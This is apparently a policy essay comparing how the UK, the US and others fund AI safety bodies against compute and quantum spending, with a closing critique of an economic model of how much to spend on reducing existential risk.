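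Ministers have usually replied that regulators should deal with AI at the point of use. Under this approach, a medical regulator checks an AI tool for hospitals and a financial regulator checks one for banks. Feryal Clark, then a minister, gave this answer in July 2025 when an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Another minister, Kanishka Narayan, repeated it in April 2026 and described AISI's role as building evidence for the government (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

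Regulating AI at the point of use works for a faulty medical device, but it doesn't address the danger described in AISI's letter. If a company uses an unreleased model to build its next one, the unreleased model has no customers, so regulators at the point of use never see it.

Legal powers have limits too. As the MPs acknowledge, most advanced models are developed by American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then delay its release there. A British rule would be much harder to enforce on a model that never leaves a laboratory in California. These limits are a good argument for an international agreement, but a weak one for having no powers at all, because most developers want British customers.

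Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to help British testing firms grow by developing Inspect into an industry standard and helping to set requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify those firms. They also want AISI to research how to verify what AI developers are doing and trace the actions of AI agents. They warn against overstretching its technical staff, for example by having AISI fund research, although it already runs a grant programme.

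Their plan would protect AISI from another dispute with Washington. But much of AISI's value to ministers comes from seeing models early, and a certification body could not have warned them about Mythos in the same way. Certification makes more sense as an addition to testing than as a replacement, and adding it would require more staff.

Burnham's four principles of 30 November include checks by independent experts, who might work inside AI companies. So far the Prime Minister has asked companies to cooperate but has not announced a law requiring it.

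AISI's accountability is also weak. In September the committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee (2026), complained to de Zoete that its meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### What CAISI has produced

CAISI has less to show, as one would expect from a budget of $10 million. In late 2024, under its old name, it worked with AISI to test versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In September 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found that agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The same month, OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI then fixed.

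The 34 new posts NIST requested would cost about $200,000 a year for each one filled, allowing for vacancies. At that rate, $10 million could pay for at most 50 people at CAISI, with nothing left for computing or contracts.

Under NIST's plans for 2027, the average cost of a CAISI report on frontier models would rise from about $2.8 million on the existing budget to $3.4 million on the requested one. Most of the extra money is for rapid testing, much of which may never appear in a published report, so the higher average does not necessarily mean worse value. The extra money for research and published evaluations works out at about $1.25 million for each additional report.

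CAISI's main advantage is that it belongs to the government that can most easily put pressure on AI companies. The September dispute showed how useful that is. It is doubtful that CAISI has enough capacity to use this advantage. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) describes frontier AI as exposing the limits of current testing systems and of how the US governs new risks.

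### Supercomputers delivered and delayed

The main project Britain has delivered so far is Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 AI chips. The government announced it in September 2023 and opened the full machine in July 2025. That is quick for a supercomputer but slow compared with the pace of AI progress. If the length of cyber tasks that AI could do alone was doubling every eight months, it grew almost sevenfold in those 22 months.

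DSIT reported in January 2026 that it had met 38 of the 50 commitments in its AI action plan, but that count is a poor measure of how much computing power exists. The AIRR's first 21 AI exaFLOPS, nearly all provided by Isambard-AI, are 5% of the 420 planned for 2030. DSIT also planned to expand the University of Cambridge's supercomputer sixfold by spring 2026 and set aside up to £250 million for cloud computing. Cambridge's machine started out much smaller than Isambard-AI, so most of the AIRR's planned growth would still be to come after that upgrade. Bidding for the new Edinburgh supercomputer had not opened by June 2026.

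Delays are common elsewhere too. In 2015 the US Department of Energy ordered a supercomputer called Aurora for Argonne National Laboratory, due in 2018. Intel dropped the chip that Aurora was supposed to use, and the department changed the order to a different machine due in 2021. Researchers got full access in January 2025, seven years after the original date, but to a far more powerful machine than the one first ordered.

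British researchers, businesses and start-ups can use the AIRR free of charge. In the US, scientists from universities, companies and laboratories compete for about 60% of the time on the Energy Department's largest open science machines through a programme called INCITE, which reserves no share for AI safety. Britain guarantees AISI part of the AIRR but has not published the size of that share, so nobody outside government can work out how much safety research the machines support.

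### Quantum milestones

In October 2022 EuroHPC chose six sites for its first quantum computers, at a planned cost of more than €100 million. It expected the machines to be available in the second half of 2023. The first, in Poznań, Poland, opened in June 2025 with 20 qubits. The next, in Ostrava, Czechia, followed that September with 24. Describing 24 qubits takes about 17 million numbers, which fit easily in a laptop's memory. These machines help scientists learn to program quantum computers and connect them to ordinary ones, but they can't yet solve problems that ordinary computers can't.

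Britain's National Quantum Computing Centre did somewhat better with a smaller programme. In February 2024 it committed £30 million to seven prototypes, using several kinds of qubit, for delivery by March 2025. In September 2025, about six months after the deadline, one supplier, Quantum Motion, announced that its machine had been installed.

The largest commitments are too recent to judge. PsiQuantum told the Australian and Queensland governments in 2024 that its Brisbane computer would be running by the end of 2027. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 lists Britain's promise to buy large quantum computers as one of the year's achievements.

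### Why cost per result is misleading

Each kind of spending has a calculable unit cost. The Isambard-AI figure assumes that every chip runs continuously for five years and excludes any running costs beyond the £225 million.

| Spending | Unit | Rough cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | One model tested | £5.5m |
| CAISI, 2027 without the increase | One published report | $2.8m |
| Isambard-AI | One hour on one chip | £0.94 |
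| EuroHPC's first quantum computers | One machine | €17m |

These numbers can't show which programme is the best value. Researchers use chip hours to get results, while a test report is itself a result but matters only if somebody acts on it. The quantum machines are mostly a way of learning how to build better ones, so their main benefit, if there is one, will come in the 2030s or later.

The costs also overlap. When AISI runs a test on Isambard-AI, the compute budget pays for the chips and AISI gets the credit for the result. AI companies spend much more to develop the models that AISI tests.

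Safety work is also hard to value because its best results are events that never happen. Suppose AISI tests 30 models and finds one serious flaw, which would have helped someone make a biological weapon. The average cost per model would be the same if it had found nothing. Finding that flaw could justify the whole budget many times over, but only if the developer would otherwise have missed it, and nobody can observe what would have happened without AISI.

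Comparing each programme with its own past performance would be more useful. AISI could report the share of major models it tested before release and the share of serious flaws that developers fixed. For a supercomputer, the measures could be how many of its available hours researchers used and how long they waited for them. A quantum programme could report how many operations its machines complete before an error spoils the result.

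## Does a small safety budget show that safety is a low priority?

Testing AI models costs far less than building supercomputers, so a small safety budget is weak evidence that a government doesn't care about safety. The evidence is stronger when the government's own officials say a safety body needs more money and it doesn't get it. This has happened in the US, where Congress has so far left CAISI at $10 million a year. Britain has a better record. It kept funding its safety institute, AISI, when it shelved £1.3 billion of compute in 2024, and it promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026.

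### From budgets to priorities

Budgets are better evidence of priorities than speeches, because a minister can praise safety without giving anything up, while money spent on safety can't be spent on anything else. In April, Liz Kendall (2026), then Technology Secretary, called AISI one of Britain's "genuinely world leading strengths" in her speech *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*. The speech included £500 million for Sovereign AI and £100 million for computing research at ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, but no new money for AISI.

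In September 2024 Haley Stevens, a Democratic member of the House Science Committee, complained that the US was spending too little on its safety institute. The Center for AI Policy took up the complaint and concluded that American "investment in safety simply doesn't match its investment in advancement". It also pointed out that opponents of compulsory testing often argue that the methods aren't good enough yet, while an institute without money can't do much to improve them.

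Most of the others who want a bigger budget for CAISI claim only that it can't do its job on $10 million. ARI and its allies argued in their letter that more money would help keep the US ahead in AI. *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* also links CAISI to American leadership. People can make these arguments without believing that the government undervalues safety.

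A small safety budget does not by itself show that safety is a low priority. To judge a government's priorities, we need to know how much good the next pound would do and whether the government is willing to spend it. A family might spend £300,000 on a house and £30 on smoke alarms, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. That wouldn't mean they cared more about the house than about their lives, because a hundred more alarms would hardly make them safer. It would be worrying, however, if an alarm broke and they refused to spend £30 on a new one.

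The argument against the US is strong when applied to additional funding, because the White House and leading members of both parties agree that CAISI needs more and the sums are small. Doubling CAISI's budget would cost about 1% of what the Energy and Defense departments committed to the Genesis Mission in fiscal 2026. In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have supported Obernolte's $100 million amendment.

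Procedure explains part of the delay. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a House rule stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million for CAISI. Two people familiar with the talks told Transformer that the rule blocked larger amounts before anyone could formally propose them. That conflicts with Roll Call's account and with House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, which lists an Obernolte amendment as "offered and withdrawn". The rule may still be why Obernolte withdrew the $100 million amendment. If so, the $20 million in the bill is weak evidence of how much the science committee values safety, though it does reflect a choice by the appropriators.

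### Salaries and supercomputers

Most of a safety body's spending goes on staff, whereas compute programmes mostly buy equipment. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. The estimate is based on about $350,000 for each technical employee, including overheads. Computing adds only 8%, or about $5.7 million, to the cost of staff and overheads.

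If Congress had provided the full $84 million in 2026, the US ratio would still have been about 14 to 1, higher than Britain's 9.7 to 1. A ratio above 10 therefore doesn't prove neglect, because even a well-funded safety body can have one. But the cost of equipment can't explain a ratio of 116 to 1.

The computing bill is also small partly because current ambitions are modest. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing facilities, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and another $67 million to $155 million a year to run. AISI has also found that cheap tests can understate what agents can do, which suggests that more thorough testing would cost more.

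Safety bodies also struggle to hire, so extra money might go unspent. Kratsios told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, but he gave this as a reason for more resources. Higher pay would help if the law allows it. A sudden tenfold budget increase would be harder to spend well, because a new team needs managers, secure offices and systems to test.

### Laws that make companies pay

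A government can also make AI safer by passing a law, and most of the cost then falls on companies. If a developer spends €50 million on the risk assessments that the EU's AI Act requires, none of that money counts toward the EU's safety budget. The EU's ratio of 55 to 1 therefore leaves out much of the safety work that results from its policies.

Britain and the US federal government can't use this defence, because neither requires companies to submit advanced models for testing. In September 2026 Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the administration hasn't said how it will check compliance, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Robert Trager, an AI governance expert cited by OMFIF in 2024, compared voluntary commitments to letting carmakers regulate themselves. Without a legal requirement, a government testing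 team is one of the few checks on what companies report about their own models, so a small budget is more worrying in Britain or the US than it would be in the EU.

The US has used other legal powers, however. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These drastic steps cost the safety budget almost nothing. The Senate's 2027 bill would give the Commerce Department's export-control bureau $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Most of that isn't AI safety spending, because the bureau's job is to protect American technology from foreign adversaries, but a tenth of it would be four times CAISI's budget.

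CAISI's small budget therefore doesn't show that the administration is unwilling to act, though it may show that the administration is willing to act without much expert advice. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the government blocked it, but that the findings had little influence on the decision. Instead, White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders argued over what to do.

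### Can public compute count as safety spending?

Supporters of public compute often present it as good for safety. Obernolte told the House Science Committee that NAIRR, the shared computing resource for academics, would give researchers the tools to develop "safe and trustworthy AI". Academics can't study how large models fail if they can't afford to run them, and companies may not want to fund research that makes their products look bad.

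How much this helps depends on who gets the computing time. For Britain's ratio to fall from 9.7 to 5, AISI would have to use about 28% of the expanded AIRR. That seems unlikely, because the AIRR also has to serve universities and start-ups across the country. A government that wants credit for safety research on its supercomputers could easily publish the share of computing time that such research receives.

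NAIRR is also short of money. *Conservative British Government Is Seizing the Day on AI* (2023), by two Stanford HAI policy staff, supported an official recommendation to spend $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years, or about $433 million a year. NAIRR got $30 million in fiscal 2026, 7% of that annual amount, while CAISI's $10 million was 12% of IFP's estimate.

Safety is not the only area of AI to fare poorly in Congress. Shared computing for academics has done slightly worse by this measure, while the Genesis Mission and other programmes backed by large departments have done well. CAISI and NAIRR are both small, new and not yet written into law, which may affect their funding as much as their subject does.

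### Is quantum a fair comparison?

Governments fund quantum research to break and protect codes, simulate molecules, navigate without GPS and build new industries. Few of these aims have anything to do with AI. A government could double its quantum budget without becoming any keener on advanced AI, so including quantum spending in a comparison with AI safety budgets can mislead.

Leaving it out changes less than one might expect. The table uses the main estimate for each country or bloc.

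| Country or bloc | Ratio with quantum | Ratio without quantum |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 9.7 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Canada | 32 to 1 | 28 to 1 |
| EU institutions | 55 to 1 | 52 to 1 |
| South Korea | 82 to 1 | 49 to 1 |
| US | 116 to 1 | 84 to 1 |
| India | 416 to 1 | 228 to 1 |

Leaving out quantum spending nearly halves India's ratio and moves South Korea just ahead of the EU. But no country goes from neglecting safety to funding it generously, so most of the argument holds without quantum. Australia's ratio can't be recalculated this way, because it is based on a single quantum deal and there is no recent compute total to use instead.

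Uncertainty alone can't explain why AI safety gets less government money than quantum computing. Ministers sometimes hesitate to fund work on AI risks because the worst ones are uncertain and may be years away. The benefits of large quantum computers are also uncertain and years away, yet Britain has promised the field a decade of funding.

Governments are also preparing for the risks of quantum computing, by replacing the encryption that a large enough quantum computer could break. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving the most important federal systems to new encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. That averages roughly $650 million a year, or 65 times CAISI's budget, to prepare for a machine that nobody had built. The figure is an estimate, not an appropriation, and replacing software across a whole government is bound to cost more than running a test team.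 Even so, it shows that a government can estimate the cost of protecting against a future technology's risks when it wants to.

### Private and charitable money

Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index. Every public budget in this comparison is small beside that. CAISI's funding from Congress was equal to about $35 for every $1 million of private investment.

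This weakens one reason for worrying about public capability spending. The US would have advanced AI with or without the Genesis Mission, so cutting the programme would do little to slow development. But the private money also means there is much more to test. If safety spending should keep pace with anything, it should be the number and power of new models, which depend mostly on private money.

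Companies and charities also fund safety work. AI companies don't publish comparable safety budgets, but if 1% of American private investment in AI went to safety, that would be $2.9 billion, nearly 300 times CAISI's budget. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, planned about $40 million in grants for technical safety research in one 2025 funding round. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which argues for a stronger CAISI. In October 2025, OpenAI's non-profit foundation committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", but didn't say over what period or how it would divide the money.

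Outside funding for safety can justify a smaller government safety budget, but the same reasoning would justify even deeper cuts to public spending on AI capabilities, because private funding for those is larger. Economists also expect companies to spend too little on safety research, because a company bears the cost of its research while everyone shares the benefit. Outside researchers can't fully replace a government team either, since a charity can't normally use classified information about weapons to test a model, and a company has a reason to be lenient when it tests its own product.

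### The opposite complaint

Some people think governments already give safety too much attention. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute in June 2025, he complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such regulation would no longer limit innovators, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Kendall called the idea of pausing AI "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests, but argued that safety work isn't meant to stifle innovation.

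This is weak as a complaint about money. AISI gets 0.4% of its department's research budget, so abolishing it would let the rest grow by about 0.4%. Delay is a more serious concern. If a government review holds up a useful model for a month, the developer loses sales and the public loses a month of use, and neither loss appears in a budget. But CAISI had only a marginal role when the US delayed GPT-5.6, so closing it would not have prevented the delay. A better-staffed team might have finished the review sooner.

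The suspicion that safety bodies serve the leading AI companies deserves more attention. Anthropic signed Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025), which asked Congress to fund NIST's AI work in full. ABC News reported that OpenAI has also asked for more money for CAISI. These companies get expert security testing for free, and they can point to voluntary testing when someone proposes a law.

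CAISI's official mission also supports the critics' case. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes CAISI under its latest name, the centre is to be "industry's primary point of contact" in government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This helps American companies, but it is hard to see how it reduces the risks of AI.

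But groups such as Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, also supported the coalition letter. A company and its critics can both want better testing. Whether a safety body publishes bad news about its own country's leading companies is a good sign of whom it serves. AISI has found vulnerabilities in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies' safety documents list some of them. Transformer found no vulnerabilities credited to CAISI in the documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable.

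CAISI's public work has leaned towards foreign models. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised it for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. The same month, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Yet NIST's website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so either the ban began later or it had exceptions. If CAISI can publish only what suits American companies, some of its $10 million should count as capability spending in the ratio.

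### Britain when money was short

Safety funding over several budgets reveals more about a government's priorities than a ratio for one year, which can't show whether the government is becoming more serious about safety. Other useful evidence includes what ministers keep when they have to make cuts and how long the funding will last.

Britain's ratio was about 8.6 to 1 in 2023, rose to 13.8 to 1 under the plans made before October 2026, and fell to 9.7 to 1 with the new money for AISI. Before this increase, AISI's yearly funding had apparently fallen from £66 million to £60 million while the government was expanding the AIRR. Anyone who judged Britain by Kendall's speech in April would have missed the increase six months later. The increase came after a summer and autumn of alarming news about AI, so it may have been more a response to events than part of a plan to put safety first.

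The 2024 cuts look like the best evidence that safety is not a low priority in Britain. A new government looking for savings shelved the exascale supercomputer but left the safety institute alone. But cutting the institute would have saved little, since it cost about £50 million a year, roughly 4% of the £1.3 billion of shelved projects. Labour also said it dropped those projects because they were unfunded. The first phase of the AIRR survived too, so ministers may simply have kept what already existed.

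Still, Labour could have closed the institute. It was less than a year old under that name, it had been a personal project of the previous Prime Minister, and no law required it. New governments often close such bodies. Keeping it shows that Labour gave it some priority, but not that Labour valued it more than compute, since the government promised up to £750 million for another Edinburgh supercomputer ten months later.

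AISI does less well on permanence. Its planned funding runs to March 2030, which is long for a young institution but much shorter than the ten years promised to quantum. The extra £120 million has no stated period. Labour has also not put AISI into law, so a future minister could close it without a vote on whether it should exist.

### The American record

CAISI's allocation has been $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, so inflation has reduced what it can buy. Congress raised total funding for NIST, which houses CAISI, by $392 million in fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ, but gave CAISI none of the increase.

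IFP reports that CAISI also received a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The loan brought CAISI's funding to about $15 million in 2026, which lowers the US ratio for that year from 116 to 78. It also explains why Transformer describes AISI's funding as almost six times CAISI's, while other reports say eight times. Because the loan covered only those two years, CAISI began fiscal 2027 with a third less money than the year before, unless some of the loan is left over. Models were improving quickly at the time.

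The administration's attempts to cut NIST's budget have not harmed CAISI. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut NIST by $325 million, but a House panel refused and instead proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported. In its 2027 request, the administration again proposed deep cuts to NIST but also proposed more than doubling CAISI's budget. Judged by these proposals, the White House has given CAISI more priority than the rest of NIST, while Congress has protected the whole agency without favouring CAISI.

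CAISI's budget is a misleading measure of its standing, though. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been doing the job since. In November ABC News reported that officials had asked CAISI's staff to answer informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will let politicians alter or suppress CAISI's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

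A government can therefore weaken a safety body while raising its budget. If Congress approves the $27 million but CAISI still can't publish its reports, the ratio will improve while the public learns less about the models. Judging a government's priorities requires looking at the safety body's independence as well as its funding.

The institute's position is also insecure. The Center for AI Policy complained in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that Congress had never formally authorised the institute, and that is still true. Obernolte's bill would authorise it and order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to another department, partly because the Commerce Department's main purpose is to promote economic growth. But authorisation would not guarantee funding. Congress kept funding the quantum programme after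 most of its authorisations expired in 2023, so annual support from appropriators seems to matter more.

### Did the new names change the work?

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

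The institute's funding doesn't suggest a retreat from safety. Four months after the change, the Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds work that almost anyone would call safety research. The change was a greater loss for people who worry mainly about discrimination than for those who worry about losing control of AI.

In May 2025, the US administration was considering renaming the AI Safety Institute the "Center for AI Safety and Leadership". A draft announcement gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The final name, Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropped "safety". ARI's Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a continuation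 of the institute's core mission, but Paulo Carvao (2025) of Harvard saw a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

Both were partly right. CAISI kept testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, with the same $10 million. In 2024 the institute also worked on detecting and watermarking AI-generated content, and its stated aims included protecting individual rights, but its current mission mentions neither. Its tasks now include tracking competition with China and opposing foreign regulation, and nobody outside the government knows how much these additions cost. If they take up a third of the budget, the US ratio for 2026 is about 175 to 1 instead of 116 to 1.

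The latest renaming has changed even less. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but some have yet to do so, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order defines super intelligence by reference to the existing legal definition of AI, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The center's opening tasks, as SSTI listed them in 2025, are nearly the same as those on NIST's website today, with "SI" in place of "AI".

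## How much should governments spend on AI safety?

Doing everything the US government has asked of CAISI would probably cost around $100 million a year, about ten times what Congress gives it. This estimate adds up the cost of the staff and computing needed for each of the centre's jobs. Other methods give very different figures. Under a proposal to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety, the US figure could be $18 million or $1.7 billion, depending on which budget is used. An economic model that weighs spending against the lives it might save suggests $310 billion a year or more, though its results seem to contain a mistake. The estimate based on CAISI's jobs is the best guide to next year's budget, while the economic model is more useful for judging whether a much larger effort could ever be worth the money.

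### A third of AI research budgets

The best-known target is for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, called for this in 2023 and was published in *Science* in May 2024.

They started from an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI papers were about safety. More computing power makes models more capable, but they argued that it would not by itself make models honest, reliable in new situations or possible to understand, so those problems need their own researchers. They also thought that being caught unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

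None of this shows that the share should be one-third in particular. Bengio and colleagues justified the size of the share only by saying it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", so it is a judgement about balance rather than a calculation. They also admitted that nobody knows whether technical work can solve these problems in time. If everything outside the safety third counts as capability spending, the proposal implies a safety ratio of 2 to 1, compared with 9.7 to 1 in Britain.

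Applying the rule to Britain means choosing a total. This could be the Spending Review's £2 billion for AI, with or without the roughly £1 billion of compute in it, or UKRI's £1.6 billion. Every total includes AISI's money. The table uses an average of £90 million a year for AISI, on the assumption that it spends its extra £120 million by March 2030.

| Total counted, April 2026 to March 2030 | £ million | A third of it, per year | AISI's share |
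|---|---|---|---|
| Spending Review money for AI, without compute | 1,120 | £93m | 32% |
| UKRI's direct AI funding, plus AISI | 1,960 | £163m | 18% |
| Spending Review money for AI, with compute | 2,120 | £177m | 17% |
| All AI and compute spending in the main British estimate | 3,053 | £254m | 12% |
| The same, plus quantum | 3,853 | £321m | 9% |

Britain almost meets the target if compute is excluded from its AI budget, but falls far short if it is included. Compute probably should be included, because running experiments on chips is a large part of AI research, while quantum computing probably shouldn't, since the proposal is about AI budgets. Including compute but not quantum makes the target £254 million a year, nearly three times AISI's average annual funding.

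Even the individual totals are uncertain. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* says the £1.6 billion leaves out "significant additional AI investment" elsewhere in UKRI's budget. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) reported that spending on AI research would rise to almost £400 million a year by 2030. Four years of spending that reaches that level only in the final year would total less than £1.6 billion, so the two figures must cover different things.

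Safety funding also extends beyond AISI. UKRI lists explainable AI and human-in-the-loop systems among its priorities, and both overlap with the research Bengio and colleagues want. If a tenth of UKRI's £1.6 billion funded such research, the safety share in the table's second row would rise from 18% to 27%.

In the US, it matters even more which total the third is taken of. A third of the $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI is about $18 million, while a third of the Genesis Mission's $5 billion is about $1.7 billion.

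A fixed share has another weakness, which is that a government can reach it by cancelling a supercomputer, without testing a single extra model.

### What is it worth paying to avoid a disaster?

Economists usually approach such questions by putting a value on reducing the risk of death. American agencies use about $10 million per life when they write safety rules. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death, not what they would accept in exchange for their lives. If 100 people each pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, together they pay $10 million and save one life on average.

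*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) values removing a 1% risk of death from AI at $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. Spread over ten years, that is $10,000 a year, or about 12% of GDP. A programme that removed the whole risk would be worth at most this much. One that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth up to $1,000 a year per person, and one that removed a hundredth would be worth up to $100.

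To find the best amount, Jones imagines one person who stands for the whole population. Over a period of, say, ten years, this person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of the period, a disaster either kills everyone or doesn't happen. Its probability, δ(x), falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to get the largest value of

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

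Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming c, V is the value of life after the period, and β reduces that value slightly because it comes later. Spending one more dollar on safety means giving up a dollar of consumption, which costs u′(c). It also lowers the risk a little, which is worth −δ′(x)βV. As long as the gain is larger than the cost, it makes sense to spend more. The best amount is where the last dollar spent buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety:

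u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) turns this into a formula for s, the share of income that should go to safety:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The first term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their yearly consumption. For a rough answer, Jones sets η at 0.01, the risk at 1%, and v at 180, because a remaining life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the three gives 1.8% of GDP.

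### Jones's results

The full model needs an assumption about how effectively spending reduces the risk. In the main case, the risk starts at 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP removes half of this removable risk, and spending the same amount again removes half of the removable risk that remains. The main case gives no weight to the welfare of future generations.

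On these assumptions, Jones finds that the US should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8 |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
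| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

Very effective spending also lowers the answer, from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money finishes most of the job.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, as Gilson (2026) notes in an article for Stanford's business school, where Jones teaches. Investors put less than that into American AI companies in 2025.

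### The percentages look too high

The model's recommended spending of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. Someone who values their life at $10 million should turn this down, because that reduction is worth only about $33,000 to them.

The likely cause is a mix-up of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but treats income and spending as ten-year amounts. This makes lives count ten times too much compared with the cost of saving them.

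If a life counts ten times too much, the effect in these equations is the same as if the risk were ten times too high, so the results in the table are right for risks ten times larger than the ones stated. Spending 15.8% of GDP makes sense for someone who thinks the risk is 10%, and 8.3% for someone who thinks it is 5%. At a risk of 1%, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. The rough answer of 1.8% also falls to 0.18% of GDP a year for ten years, which is still about $56 billion a year, more than 5,000 times CAISI's allocation.

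Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, so neither figure is an extreme view in the field. But these are opinions about something that has never happened, and a government could reasonably give them less weight than accident statistics.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion without relying on concern for people who haven't been born. They say standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They don't think democracies should base policy on the huge number of people who might live in the future, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

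### If spending does little

The effectiveness of spending, which nobody has measured, matters as much as the size of the risk. In the corrected main case, where the risk is 10%, the best amount to spend would fall from 15.8% to 7.2% of GDP if spending a year's GDP removed only a fifth of the removable risk. If it removed less than about 15% of the removable risk, the best amount would be zero. It would also be zero if no amount of spending could remove more than a tenth of the whole risk.

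The model is of little use for judging small budgets, because it starts from a guess about what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve. A break-even calculation is more useful. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so an $84 million budget is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of everyone dying that year by 1 in 40 million. If the risk is 1% over a decade, the safety body would have to remove about one part in 40,000 of that year's risk. Under Jones's main assumptions, it would remove only about one part in 100,000, which is too little. If the risk is 10%, removing one part in 400,000 would be enough, and the budget would easily be worthwhile.

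The case for spending is simpler for smaller disasters. An attack that killed 10,000 people would be a loss of $100 billion at the same value per life. A safety body costing $84 million a year would pay for itself if it prevented one such attack every 1,200 years. It is much easier to believe that a good testing team could do this than to believe any particular figure for extinction risk.

Large sums are harder to defend, partly because it is unclear what they would buy. Jones's main comparison is with Covid-19, when the US gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Most of that was lost economic activity rather than government spending on research. A share of GDP for AI safety could likewise include the cost of delaying a dangerous model, so it shouldn't be read as a proposed budget for a safety institute.

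### Pricing the work

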